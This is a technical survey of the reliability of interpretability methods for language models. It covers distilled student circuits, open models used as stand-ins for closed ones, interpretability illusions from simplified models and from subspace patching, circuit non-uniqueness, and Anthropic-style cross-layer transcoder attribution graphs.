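Finding out whether a student works like its teacher requires looking inside both. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) does this for GPT-2 and its student DistilGPT2, which has half as many layers. The main task was to continue a number sequence hidden among other words, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". Each model's score was how much more strongly it predicted the correct next number than the last number in the prompt.

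Haskins and Adams ablated attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) and MLPs one at a time, replacing their activations with averages from scrambled prompts. A component stayed in the circuit if ablating it lowered the score by at least 20%. Each circuit on its own kept about 80% of its model's score, and ablating the whole circuit made both models assign slightly more probability to the wrong answer than to the right one. They then worked out what each head did from its attention patterns and matched the heads that did the same job.

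| What the head does | Effect of ablation in GPT-2 | Effect in DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices repeated items | −28% | no such head |
| Detects the numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moves the numbers to the final position | −42% | −73% |
| Finds the next number | −35% | −78% |

The student preserves the outline of the computation, so we would learn something true about GPT-2 by studying it. But we would also be misled. We would miss the head that detects repeated items, and an MLP in GPT-2 that pushes towards repeating the last number instead of giving the next one. Two other MLPs in GPT-2 appear to be merged into one in the student. Someone who ablated the student's next-number head would conclude that the ability depends almost entirely on it, but GPT-2 keeps about two thirds of its score without the corresponding head.

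The student also relied more on single components in two other pairs, BERT with DistilBERT and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a 4-billion-parameter student. Across the three pairs, ablating a component did on average 2.6 to 4 times as much damage in the student as in the teacher. Size probably explains some of this. DistilGPT2 has half as many components as GPT-2, so each would matter twice as much if the work were spread evenly, but the measured ratio for that pair was 4.

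Haskins and Adams also propose a single score for how well two models' components line up on a task:

$$A = \text{average of } \; s\,\big(1 - |t - u|\big).$$

The average covers all the teacher's components, each paired with the student component whose activations are most similar. For each pair, $s$ is that similarity, and $t$ and $u$ are the teacher and student components' influence on the task, scaled so that the most influential component in each model gets 1. On the number task, the Llama pair scored 0.98, the GPT-2 pair 0.95 and the BERT pair 0.89. Even GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which have different architectures and are not teacher and student, scored 0.77. The method also inflates the score, because several teacher components can share one partner and pairs that matter little in either model still add their full similarity. As a result, a few large differences in important components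 barely lower the average.

The circuit comparison rests on a few simple tasks and partly on manual judgments about what each head does. Haskins and Adams say the heads' particular roles may not carry over to other tasks, though they saw similar changes when they repeated the analysis on the task of completing sentences about John and Mary.

If students don't learn the teacher's mechanism on their own, researchers can train them to. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) adds an objective that rewards the student for having activations similar to the teacher's in chosen circuits. Its stated aim is to transfer particular abilities, not to prove that the two circuits are equivalent. A student and teacher with similar activations can still respond differently to an intervention.

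### Can an open model explain a closed one?

Outside researchers can't see the internals of many widely used models, so they study open models and hope the findings carry over to closed ones. *Surrogate Fidelity* tested whether they do on eleven models: four from the Qwen 2.5 family, four Llamas, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The four benchmarks were BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage), WinoGrande (choosing the word that fills a blank), ANLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and RACE (multiple-choice reading questions).

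For a true-or-false question, the study summarizes a model's answer by its log-odds,

$$\ell = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}),$$

which one can compute from the probabilities that some companies' interfaces return. Its attributions are the changes in $\ell$ after removing one sentence or word. The study compares models at four levels:

- *Prediction fidelity* is the squared correlation between two models' log-odds.
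- *Attribution fidelity* is the same for their attributions.
- *Mechanistic fidelity* compares internal signals, such as attention, and so needs two open models.
- *Cross-level fidelity* measures how well an open model's internal signals predict another model's attributions.

A removal changes the model's final internal vector by some amount $\Delta z$, and the attribution depends on both the size and the direction of that change:

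$$\Delta\ell = \|\Delta z\|\,\|v\|\,\cos(\Delta z, v),$$

where $v$ is the direction in the model's final layer that separates "true" from "false". These are the median results on BoolQ:

| What the study compared | Median $r^2$ |
|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.718 |
| Attributions, removing a sentence | 0.451 |
| Attributions, removing a word | 0.168 |
| Average attention | 0.904 |
| Size of the internal change | 0.843 |
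| Direction of the internal change relative to $v$ | 0.201 |
| One model's attention and another's attributions | 0.002 |

Random variation between runs explains almost none of the disagreement on attributions. Repeated runs show that if it were the only source of disagreement, every pair could still reach an $r^2$ of at least 0.91. The fall in agreement from sentences to single words was also about as large among the open models, whose results don't vary between runs.

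The internal signals that agree best across models are poor indicators of what the answers depend on. Two models can attend to the same words and still respond differently when those words are removed. The figure of 0.002 slightly understates how much attention explains, because attention is never negative while an attribution can be. If we ignore the sign and consider only how much each sentence matters, attention explains about 20% of the variance. The high agreement on the size of the internal change also makes the models look more alike than they are. Much of that agreement arises because removing part of the instructions disturbs every model, and it falls to 0.60 for sentences in the passage alone.

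### How much of the gap is agreement on the answer?

Pooling true and false questions inflates the agreement on predictions, so comparing 0.718 for predictions with 0.451 for attributions is not quite fair, and it doesn't establish that models agree on the answer but not on the reasons for it. Suppose two models both average +5 on questions whose answer is "true" and −5 on those whose answer is "false", with unrelated variation around these averages (a standard deviation of 2). With equally many questions of each kind, $r^2$ is about 0.74, although the models share nothing beyond the answer. Attributions avoid this inflation because they are differences in log-odds, so a constant offset for each answer cancels out.

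*Surrogate Fidelity* therefore repeated the comparison within each answer class:

| Questions | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Most of the gap between agreement on predictions and agreement on attributions disappears within a single class, and the gap reverses on questions that both models answer correctly. The study therefore does not show that models agree less on reasons than on fine degrees of confidence. It shows that high pooled agreement on predictions is weak evidence of how closely the attributions agree. Pooled agreement is still useful for choosing between surrogates, because pairs of models that ranked high on predictions nearly always ranked high on attributions too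 (a rank correlation of 0.94).

Changing the instructions instead of removing text gave much lower agreement. On 400 ANLI questions, the study replaced the standard instructions with alternatives written by a prompt-optimization program. The models' predictions became more alike, with the average $r^2$ rising from 0.385 to 0.480. But the changes that the new instructions caused in those predictions were only weakly correlated across models, with an average $r^2$ of 0.092.

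The method needs probabilities for particular answers, so the study had to exclude the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't provide them. It also covers only questions with a fixed set of answers. On BoolQ, the researchers dropped cases where an interface left out a probability, and these were the cases where the closed model was most confident. Closed models can also change without notice. Gemini gave identical outputs in five repeat runs, but they differed from its outputs two months earlier. The most important limit for mechanistic faithfulness is that the study changed only prompts, never values inside a model, so even a perfect score would leave the intermediate steps untested.

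### When Qwen can explain GPT-4o

An average over all questions hides the cases where a stand-in works well. *Surrogate Fidelity* looked for a way to identify these cases using only the open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, which stood in for GPT-4o. For each BoolQ question, it removed the passage sentence that most supported Qwen's answer and measured how much the answer weakened. It then selected the one-third of questions with the largest drop, where Qwen's answer depended heavily on one sentence.

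On those questions, Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential passage sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. Chance would give 29%, and picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question gives 63%, so Qwen adds useful information, though less than the 82% suggests. The pattern held for all six models that the researchers could reach only through an interface, and it also held with a smaller Llama model as the stand-in. Selecting the questions on which Qwen was most confident did not improve the match. The median match across the six models was 57% on the most confident third of questions and 61% on the others.

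The filter works mainly for questions that Qwen answers "true". A single sentence often states a "true" answer outright, but a "false" answer may depend on something the passage doesn't mention, which removing sentences can't reveal. Qwen also doesn't explain another model's mistakes unless it makes them too. The filter predicts good agreement on a third of the questions. When the other model got one of these wrong and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, the two models' most influential sentences matched 66% to 80% of the time, depending on the other model. When the other model was wrong but Qwen was right, they matched only 40% to 49% of the time, no better than on the questions the filter rejected.

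## Do simplified representations and pruned circuits hold up on new inputs?

Simplified representations and pruned circuits often stop matching the original model on new inputs, even when they match it almost perfectly on familiar ones. These surrogates may not keep the original's mechanism, although they keep more of its structure and weights than a separately trained imitator does.

### A test with balanced brackets

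Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test of this assumption in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets, such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket.

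The trained models seemed to do this much as a human-written solution does. The first layer works out how deeply nested each position is, and attention in the second layer uses the depth to find the matching bracket. Each position has a query vector and a key vector, and it attends most to the positions whose keys have the largest dot product with its query. Friedman and colleagues simplified this second step in three ways:

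- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions along which the keys and queries vary most. They kept the first few and discarded the rest.
- Clustering replaces each key and query with the nearest of a small set of typical vectors.
- One-hot attention gives all the attention to the highest-scoring position instead of spreading it over several.

They fitted the first two to 1,000 training strings, while the third needs no data. They compared each simplified model with the original on new strings. Some of these strings repeated a pattern of opening and closing brackets from the training data with different bracket types, some had unfamiliar patterns, and some had deeper nesting than any training string. The original model's accuracy was perfect on familiar patterns, nearly perfect on unfamiliar ones and about 75% on deeper nesting.

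With only four of the 32 dimensions left, the SVD version matched nearly all of the original model's predictions on familiar patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, it differed considerably from the original, which still got almost all of them right. The clustered version had the same weakness. The version with one-hot attention matched the original well except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate.

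### Why one surrogate does worse than the original and another does better

SVD ranks directions by how much the vectors in the sample vary along them, not by how much they matter to the prediction. One of the leading directions separated odd depths from even ones. When the compressed model attended to the wrong position on unfamiliar patterns, that position was generally an even number of positions away from the right one. The model had kept the distinction between odd and even depths but lost some of the finer ones. Coarse information may be enough for familiar strings, so testing on those might not reveal the loss.

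An eight-dimensional version reproduced some of the original model's mistakes at ordinary depths, such as attending to a bracket two levels too high or too low. But it failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data might make it match the original more closely. That requires knowing which new inputs matter, and SVD could still discard a feature that is important but weakly represented.

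One-hot attention does better than the original because it puts all its attention on the bracket with the highest score. At greater depths, the original often scores the right bracket highest but still gives too much attention to others. If the right bracket's score is 3 higher than each competitor's, it gets $e^3/(e^3+5)$, or 80%, of the original's attention with five competitors, but only 33% with 40. Someone relying on this surrogate would therefore overestimate how well the original copes with deep nesting, which is more dangerous than underestimating it if the aim is to find out where a model breaks.

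### The same gap in computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on four-layer transformers that predict the next character of a program. They trained the models on Java functions and used SVD to simplify one attention head at a time. Among characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified models agreed with it more often in Java than in JavaScript, PHP or Go. There was no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

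The gap was larger for closing brackets and names that appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text. Compressing one head to 16 dimensions cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. That head seems to copy earlier text, as in the "Aunt Sally" example. Simplifications may therefore be least reliable for the precise, algorithm-like steps that mechanistic explanations most often describe.

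These were small models, and each test simplified only one part. Simplifying a whole circuit at once could produce larger gaps.

### Many circuits can match the same behaviour

Researchers also choose pruned circuits by how well they match the original network on a particular set of prompts. The match depends on the ablation method, and several different circuits can match equally well.

A small network shows how this happens. It computes XOR, which is "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and it does so in two ways at once:

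$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1), \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1).$$

The network answers "yes" if $A+B$ is above ½. One circuit keeps only $A$ and the other only $B$.

| Input | $A$ | $B$ | Original | $A$ alone | $B$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | no | no | no |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | no | no | no |
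| (0.4, 0.4) | 0 | 0.8 | yes | no | yes |
| (0, 10) | 10 | −8 | yes | yes | no |

Both circuits are perfect on the four standard inputs, and they share no neurons. Testing on new inputs shows that neither circuit is the whole mechanism, but it doesn't show which is better, because each circuit fails where the other succeeds. If (0.4, 0.4) is a noisy version of (0, 0), the right answer is "no", and the first circuit is more accurate than the original network, just as one-hot attention was.

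A trained network can contain many circuits that match its behavior. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit in it and found 85 that made no errors. They also tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

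Searching the network for a proposed algorithm did not give a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 places where one or the other fitted perfectly, meaning that the network and the algorithm gave the same outputs after matching interventions. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

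The count of 85 includes every circuit that works, so some are probably near-copies that differ by a connection with no effect. The networks were also tiny. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, so models trained on more tasks may have fewer alternative explanations. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

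No one can list every circuit in a language model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which such a model's circuits can fail to be unique. Non-uniqueness means that two different circuits both match the model within some tolerance, and strong non-uniqueness means that they also share few connections. Non-uniqueness is almost unavoidable, because adding one useless connection to a circuit creates a second circuit that also matches. Strong non-uniqueness is more serious, because the two circuits could give quite different accounts of how the model works. It is also plausible, since Makou and colleagues cite several studies in which models ran more than one algorithm in parallel for the same task.

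*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods never check whether a task has a single mechanism. They average each connection's importance over all the prompts and return one circuit. If a model used one mechanism for half the prompts and another for the rest, that circuit could be a mixture that describes neither mechanism.

How well a circuit holds up also depends on whether it is made of whole components or individual neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of whole components were consistent within a task, but overlapped so much between tasks that ablating one task's circuit damaged other tasks as much as its own. Ablating a circuit made of neurons damaged its own task far more than others, but few of the same neurons recurred across a task's prompts.

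Méloux and colleagues say that having many explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control behaviour. But current criteria are not enough for understanding how the network works. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because a circuit with one extra neuron is not obviously less true.

### Can an intervention work through an unused pathway?

Interventions on internal values should help to choose between such explanations, but they can mislead too. Interchange interventions are also called activation patching. Subspace patching copies over only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from input $A$ into input $B$ gives

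$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v .$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction $v$ so that patching along it changes the output as desired. Researchers then often conclude that $v$ stores the variable they are looking for.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this conclusion can be wrong. Their toy network copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden values:

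$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 .$$

The third value carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output ("disconnected"), while the second could affect the output but is always zero ("dormant"). Patching from $x=5$ into $x=1$ along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which mixes the first two, changes the hidden values to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is then $2\cdot2+1=5$, the same as if the patch had changed the signal. But the third value is still 1. The output changed because variation in the disconnected value made the dormant one nonzero through the patch.

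Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small when it completes sentences about John and Mary. They looked for a direction that encodes which name came first and measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A 100% reduction removes the preference on average, and a larger one reverses it.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
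|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual-stream direction passes both checks. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part of it that cannot influence the output is removed, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

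They expect such directions in most MLPs that sit between two components communicating through the residual stream. GPT-2's MLPs have 3,072 neurons but write to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activations are disconnected, and some of these will usually vary with the variable of interest. Fact editing can mislead in the same way. A small change to an MLP's weights can make a model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but that doesn't show that the MLP stored the tower's location.

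### The reply, and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" and argue that sound explanations can fail the same test. In the toy network, everyone agrees that $(0,0,1)$ is a sound direction. Yet part of it is disconnected, because raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with this vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

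That figure depends on using the shortened vector without rescaling it. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the line that the remaining part spans, which means rescaling it to length 1. The patch then gives 5, the full effect, contrary to Wu and colleagues' claim that rescaling would make the direction look even more illusory. The test still fails in the toy network, because the supposedly illusory direction also keeps its full effect after rescaling, and with a single output the test cannot distinguish the two directions. Without rescaling, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, so it looks better than the sound one.

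Wu and colleagues also point out that the toy network can be read as computing $x - x + x$. Changing $x$ from 1 to 5 should raise the output by 4. Patching contributes 4 along $(0,0,1)$, another 4 along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, and −4 along $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$. On this reading, the "illusory" direction is a real copy of the signal that another copy normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels in the toy network are artificial, but they think such cancellation is unlikely to be common in real models, particularly because such directions appear even with random MLP weights.

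Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. In GPT-2, the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components contribute to the answer, so halving the model's preference by patching just one is an important effect. In the factual-recall tests, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may only make the model return one particular answer.

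When Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment, they, like Makelov and colleagues, found the name-order information in the residual stream and hardly any in the MLP. The two groups still disagree about what a successful patch through a normally inactive pathway would show. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". That is reasonable if the aim is to control the model. But Makelov and colleagues have the better argument if the aim is to explain what the model does on ordinary inputs, because those inputs never activate the pathway.

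### Newer evidence

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* why a learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In the GPT-2 case, the rest of the MLP's activation would have to contribute about −55%.

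How far the effect of patching a DAS direction exceeds that of patching the whole state depends largely on the training objective. In one small model, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the last internal state before the output, where replacing the whole state has the same effect as changing the input. Patching a DAS direction trained in the usual way had three times that effect. Changing only the objective, so that the direction was trained to match the effect of patching the whole state, removed most of the excess across fourteen models. They recommend always reporting the effect of patching the whole state alongside that of the learned direction. An excess alone doesn't prove an illusion, since patching the sound residual-stream direction in GPT-2 also had a larger effect than patching the whole state.

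*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that common interventions often push a model into internal states that it doesn't reach on ordinary inputs. This can be harmless, or it can activate a pathway that the model never normally uses. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters to test how easily interventions activate them. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before.

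Liu and Chen trained DAS on the altered models. When the task was to choose "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of its successful patches relied mainly on the planted pathways, for the three more conspicuous kinds of pathway. On subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from under 1% to 76%. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly 100% to under 5%. The penalty didn't work when Liu and Chen also barred DAS from the directions that carry the real signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still used the planted pathways.

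These results show that training can find a hidden pathway if one exists, but not that ordinary models have such pathways. To look for them in unmodified models, Liu and Chen forced later neurons back into their normal range and measured how much of each patch's effect disappeared. At most 0.8% of successful standard patches depended heavily on abnormal activity. When they barred DAS from the most obvious directions in Pythia-6.9B, none of its 2,232 successful patches did. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successful patches on subject–verb agreement with the same restriction depended heavily on abnormal activity, though Liu and Chen could not confirm that the mechanism was wrong.

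This is good evidence that conspicuous hidden pathways are rare in these models and tasks. It provides little evidence about subtler pathways, in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. When Liu and Chen planted pathways of that kind, their check detected at most 2.6% of the patches that worked through those pathways.

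## How does a transcoder replacement model work, and do its predictions hold in the original?

A transcoder replacement model can match the original model exactly on the one prompt it is built for, but only with correction terms. When researchers change something inside both models, the two respond fairly similarly one layer later and less similarly after that.

*Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, gives the fullest account of the method. It applies the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

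### The cross-layer transcoder

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) reads one MLP's input and imitates that MLP's output. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) covers the whole network. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later layer. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations there are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell x^\ell),$$

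where JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output $y^\ell$ adds up what all the features so far write to that layer:

$$\hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

A feature therefore has one direction that it reads and a separate direction that it writes for each later layer. Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

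$$L_{\mathrm{MSE}} = \sum_\ell \|\hat y^\ell - y^\ell\|^2, \qquad L_{\mathrm{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec},i}\|\,a^\ell_i\big).$$

These terms serve the same purposes as the two terms of the per-layer transcoder's loss. But tanh levels off at 1, so a feature that is already strongly active adds hardly any more to the penalty if it becomes stronger. This comes closer to counting active features than the earlier penalty, which grows in proportion to activation. Multiplying by the length of the decoder vectors prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking a feature's activation and lengthening its decoder vectors to compensate.

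A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) gives shorter explanations than per-layer transcoders (PLTs) because its features can write to many layers. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so later layers have to amplify old information to keep it from becoming too small relative to the rest. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLTs produced a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen features, while the CLT collapsed them into features at the first layer. However, the CLT may skip steps that the original model performs.

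The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active on each token (the L0). For Haiku, a CLT with 30 million features had an error of 21.7% and an L0 of 235. If these are squared errors, as in the training loss, the typical error is about a third the size of the signal for the 18-layer model and almost half for Haiku.

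### Replacing every MLP at once

Dunefsky and colleagues tested their transcoders by replacing one MLP at a time and measuring how much the model's prediction loss rose. The replacement model in *Circuit Tracing* replaces all the MLPs at once and leaves attention to run as usual. The replacements only approximate the MLPs' outputs, and their errors can build up from layer to layer.

The 50% agreement reported earlier for the 18-layer replacement model was measured only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with limited confidence, so the replacement model got half of them wrong. Barez and colleagues quote the figure simply as agreement on about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Agreement on unfiltered text would probably be higher.

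### How the match on one prompt becomes exact

Explaining a model that is so often wrong would reveal little about the original, so *Circuit Tracing* builds a local replacement model for each prompt it studies. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, adapt the method to image generators and spell out three substitutions, none of which changes the output on the chosen input:

- Normalization keeps dividing by the number it used on the original run.
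- Attention keeps the pattern it had on that run, so it still moves information between positions but no longer decides where to look.
- Each MLP becomes its transcoder plus a stored error, $e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$, which stays constant from then on.

All the activations and outputs now match the original's because the stored error supplies whatever the transcoder gets wrong. Even a transcoder that always returned zero would give a perfect match, because the errors would supply every MLP output. As with Golden's matrices, we can't infer anything about mechanism from an exact match on one prompt.

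The local replacement model becomes approximate again when its inputs or activations change. Suppose a layer computes $x^2$ and its transcoder computes $2x$. On a prompt where $x = 3$, the outputs are 9 and 6, so the stored error is 3 and the local replacement computes $2x + 3$. If an intervention raises $x$ to 4, the original layer gives 16 and the replacement gives 11.

### The attribution graph

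Once attention, normalization and errors are constant, the only nonlinearity left is the features' activation threshold. This makes it possible to break down each feature's input into separate contributions. The result is an attribution graph, which has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell\to t}\, W_{\mathrm{enc},t},$$

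where $a_s$ is the source's activation, the $W_{\mathrm{dec},s}$ are the directions it writes, and $W_{\mathrm{enc},t}$ is the direction the target reads. $J_{\ell\to t}$ is a Jacobian that treats MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization as constants, so it includes only routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention. Influence that passes through other features appears in the graph as a path of several edges.

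Apart from constant terms, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold is applied. For example, a feature might receive 3 from one feature, 1.5 from another, −0.5 from a token and 1 from an error node, for a total of 5. With a threshold of 2.5, its activation is 5. Removing the first feature's contribution lowers the total to 2, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls to 0 instead of 2. The edges account for the current activation, but they aren't enough to predict the effect of a large change.

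This accounting is exact for the local replacement model, but it does not show whether the original model's MLPs pass information along the same routes.

Each graph covers a single prompt. The connections between transcoder features are the same for every prompt, so they should also support more general claims, but *Circuit Tracing* found most of them hard to use. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection, even if the two are never active together. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections led to unrelated or uninterpretable features. Even among the strongest millionth of positive connections in a sample, a significant share joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Weighting each connection by how often both features were active made the ranking easier to interpret, but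 also made it depend heavily on the choice of text.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Because a graph can have millions of edges, researchers need a measure of which nodes matter. *Circuit Tracing* takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of these rescaled edges, the total influence along paths of every length is

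$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I .$$

Equivalently, a node's influence is the probability that a random walk passes through it. The walk starts at the output and steps backwards, choosing each incoming edge with a probability equal to its weight. Token and error nodes have no incoming edges, so every walk ends at one of them.

The replacement score is the chance that the walk ends at a token rather than an error. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on influential nodes.

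In a chain of five steps where each node gets 90% of its input from the node before it and 10% from errors, the completeness score is 0.90. The replacement score is $0.9^5 = 0.59$, because one error anywhere breaks the path. On a prompt that *Circuit Tracing* offers as representative, "Examiner interviews are available via", the scores were as follows:

| Surrogate (10 million features) | Replacement score | Completeness score |
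|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The two surrogates account for individual steps about equally well, with completeness scores of 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the PLTs. Most of the CLT's advantage seems to come from having fewer steps. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from token to output was 2.3 steps long for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs. Raising each completeness score to the power of its path length gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the actual replacement scores. This check is rough because it combines figures from two prompts. A high replacement score is weak evidence that a CLT works like the original model, because skipping steps raises the score whether or not the original skips them.

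Neither score involves intervening on the original model. A surrogate with no reconstruction error would get 1 on both, however it computed its outputs. The scores also use absolute values, which hide cancellation. Contributions of +5 and −4 count as 5 and 4, although their joint effect is 1.

### How much pruning removes

To make a graph readable, *Circuit Tracing* ranks the nodes by influence and keeps those that together account for 80% of it. It then keeps the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. The authors chose both thresholds by hand. On a prompt where the model completes an acronym, the cost of pruning looks like this:

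| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

These scores count everything that pruning removed as error. The default graph has 55 nodes, which leave about 30% of the weighted input unexplained.

Published diagrams are smaller still. Researchers group similar features into "supernodes" by hand and show only the groups they find most interesting. *Circuit Tracing* does not measure how much of the behaviour the published diagrams account for, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a math problem". The website Neuronpedia calculates both scores for such selections. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that these scores count only influence through the grouped features, so they aren't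 comparable with scores for a full graph.

### The fit on other models

Several groups have since built similar surrogates for open models. A joint account by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI, Google DeepMind and Decode, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, compares two kinds on GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Cross-layer transcoders generally got higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters, though the difference wasn't dramatic.

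The same experiments show that improving one measure of fit need not improve another. The researchers fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 transcoders to bring the model's predictions closer to the original's when every MLP was replaced and no error terms were added. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the unexplained variance hardly changed (0.226 before and 0.23 after) and the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Adding a direct linear connection from each transcoder's input to its output reduced the reconstruction error but generally didn't improve the replacement score, because the connection also passes on errors from earlier layers. The part of the output it supplies counts towards a better reconstruction but not towards a higher replacement score.

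Shabalin and Piotrowski found another case where different measures gave conflicting results. Graphs built from the original model's most active neurons got lower replacement scores than graphs built from one family of published transcoders, but a lightly corrected selection of neurons did better than transcoders on KL divergence.

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained CLTs for GPT-2 and the same size of Llama model. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95, well above the 18-layer model's 0.61 and 0.80. But their CLTs left 20% to 30% of the variance unexplained, about twice the error of the 18-layer CLT. Differences in models and prompts probably explain why their scores are higher even though their error is larger. The example graph in *CLT-Forge*, with a score of 0.77, is for the easy prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', while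 *Circuit Tracing* used 260 passages chosen to exclude easy tokens. Draye and colleagues also tried training directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable.

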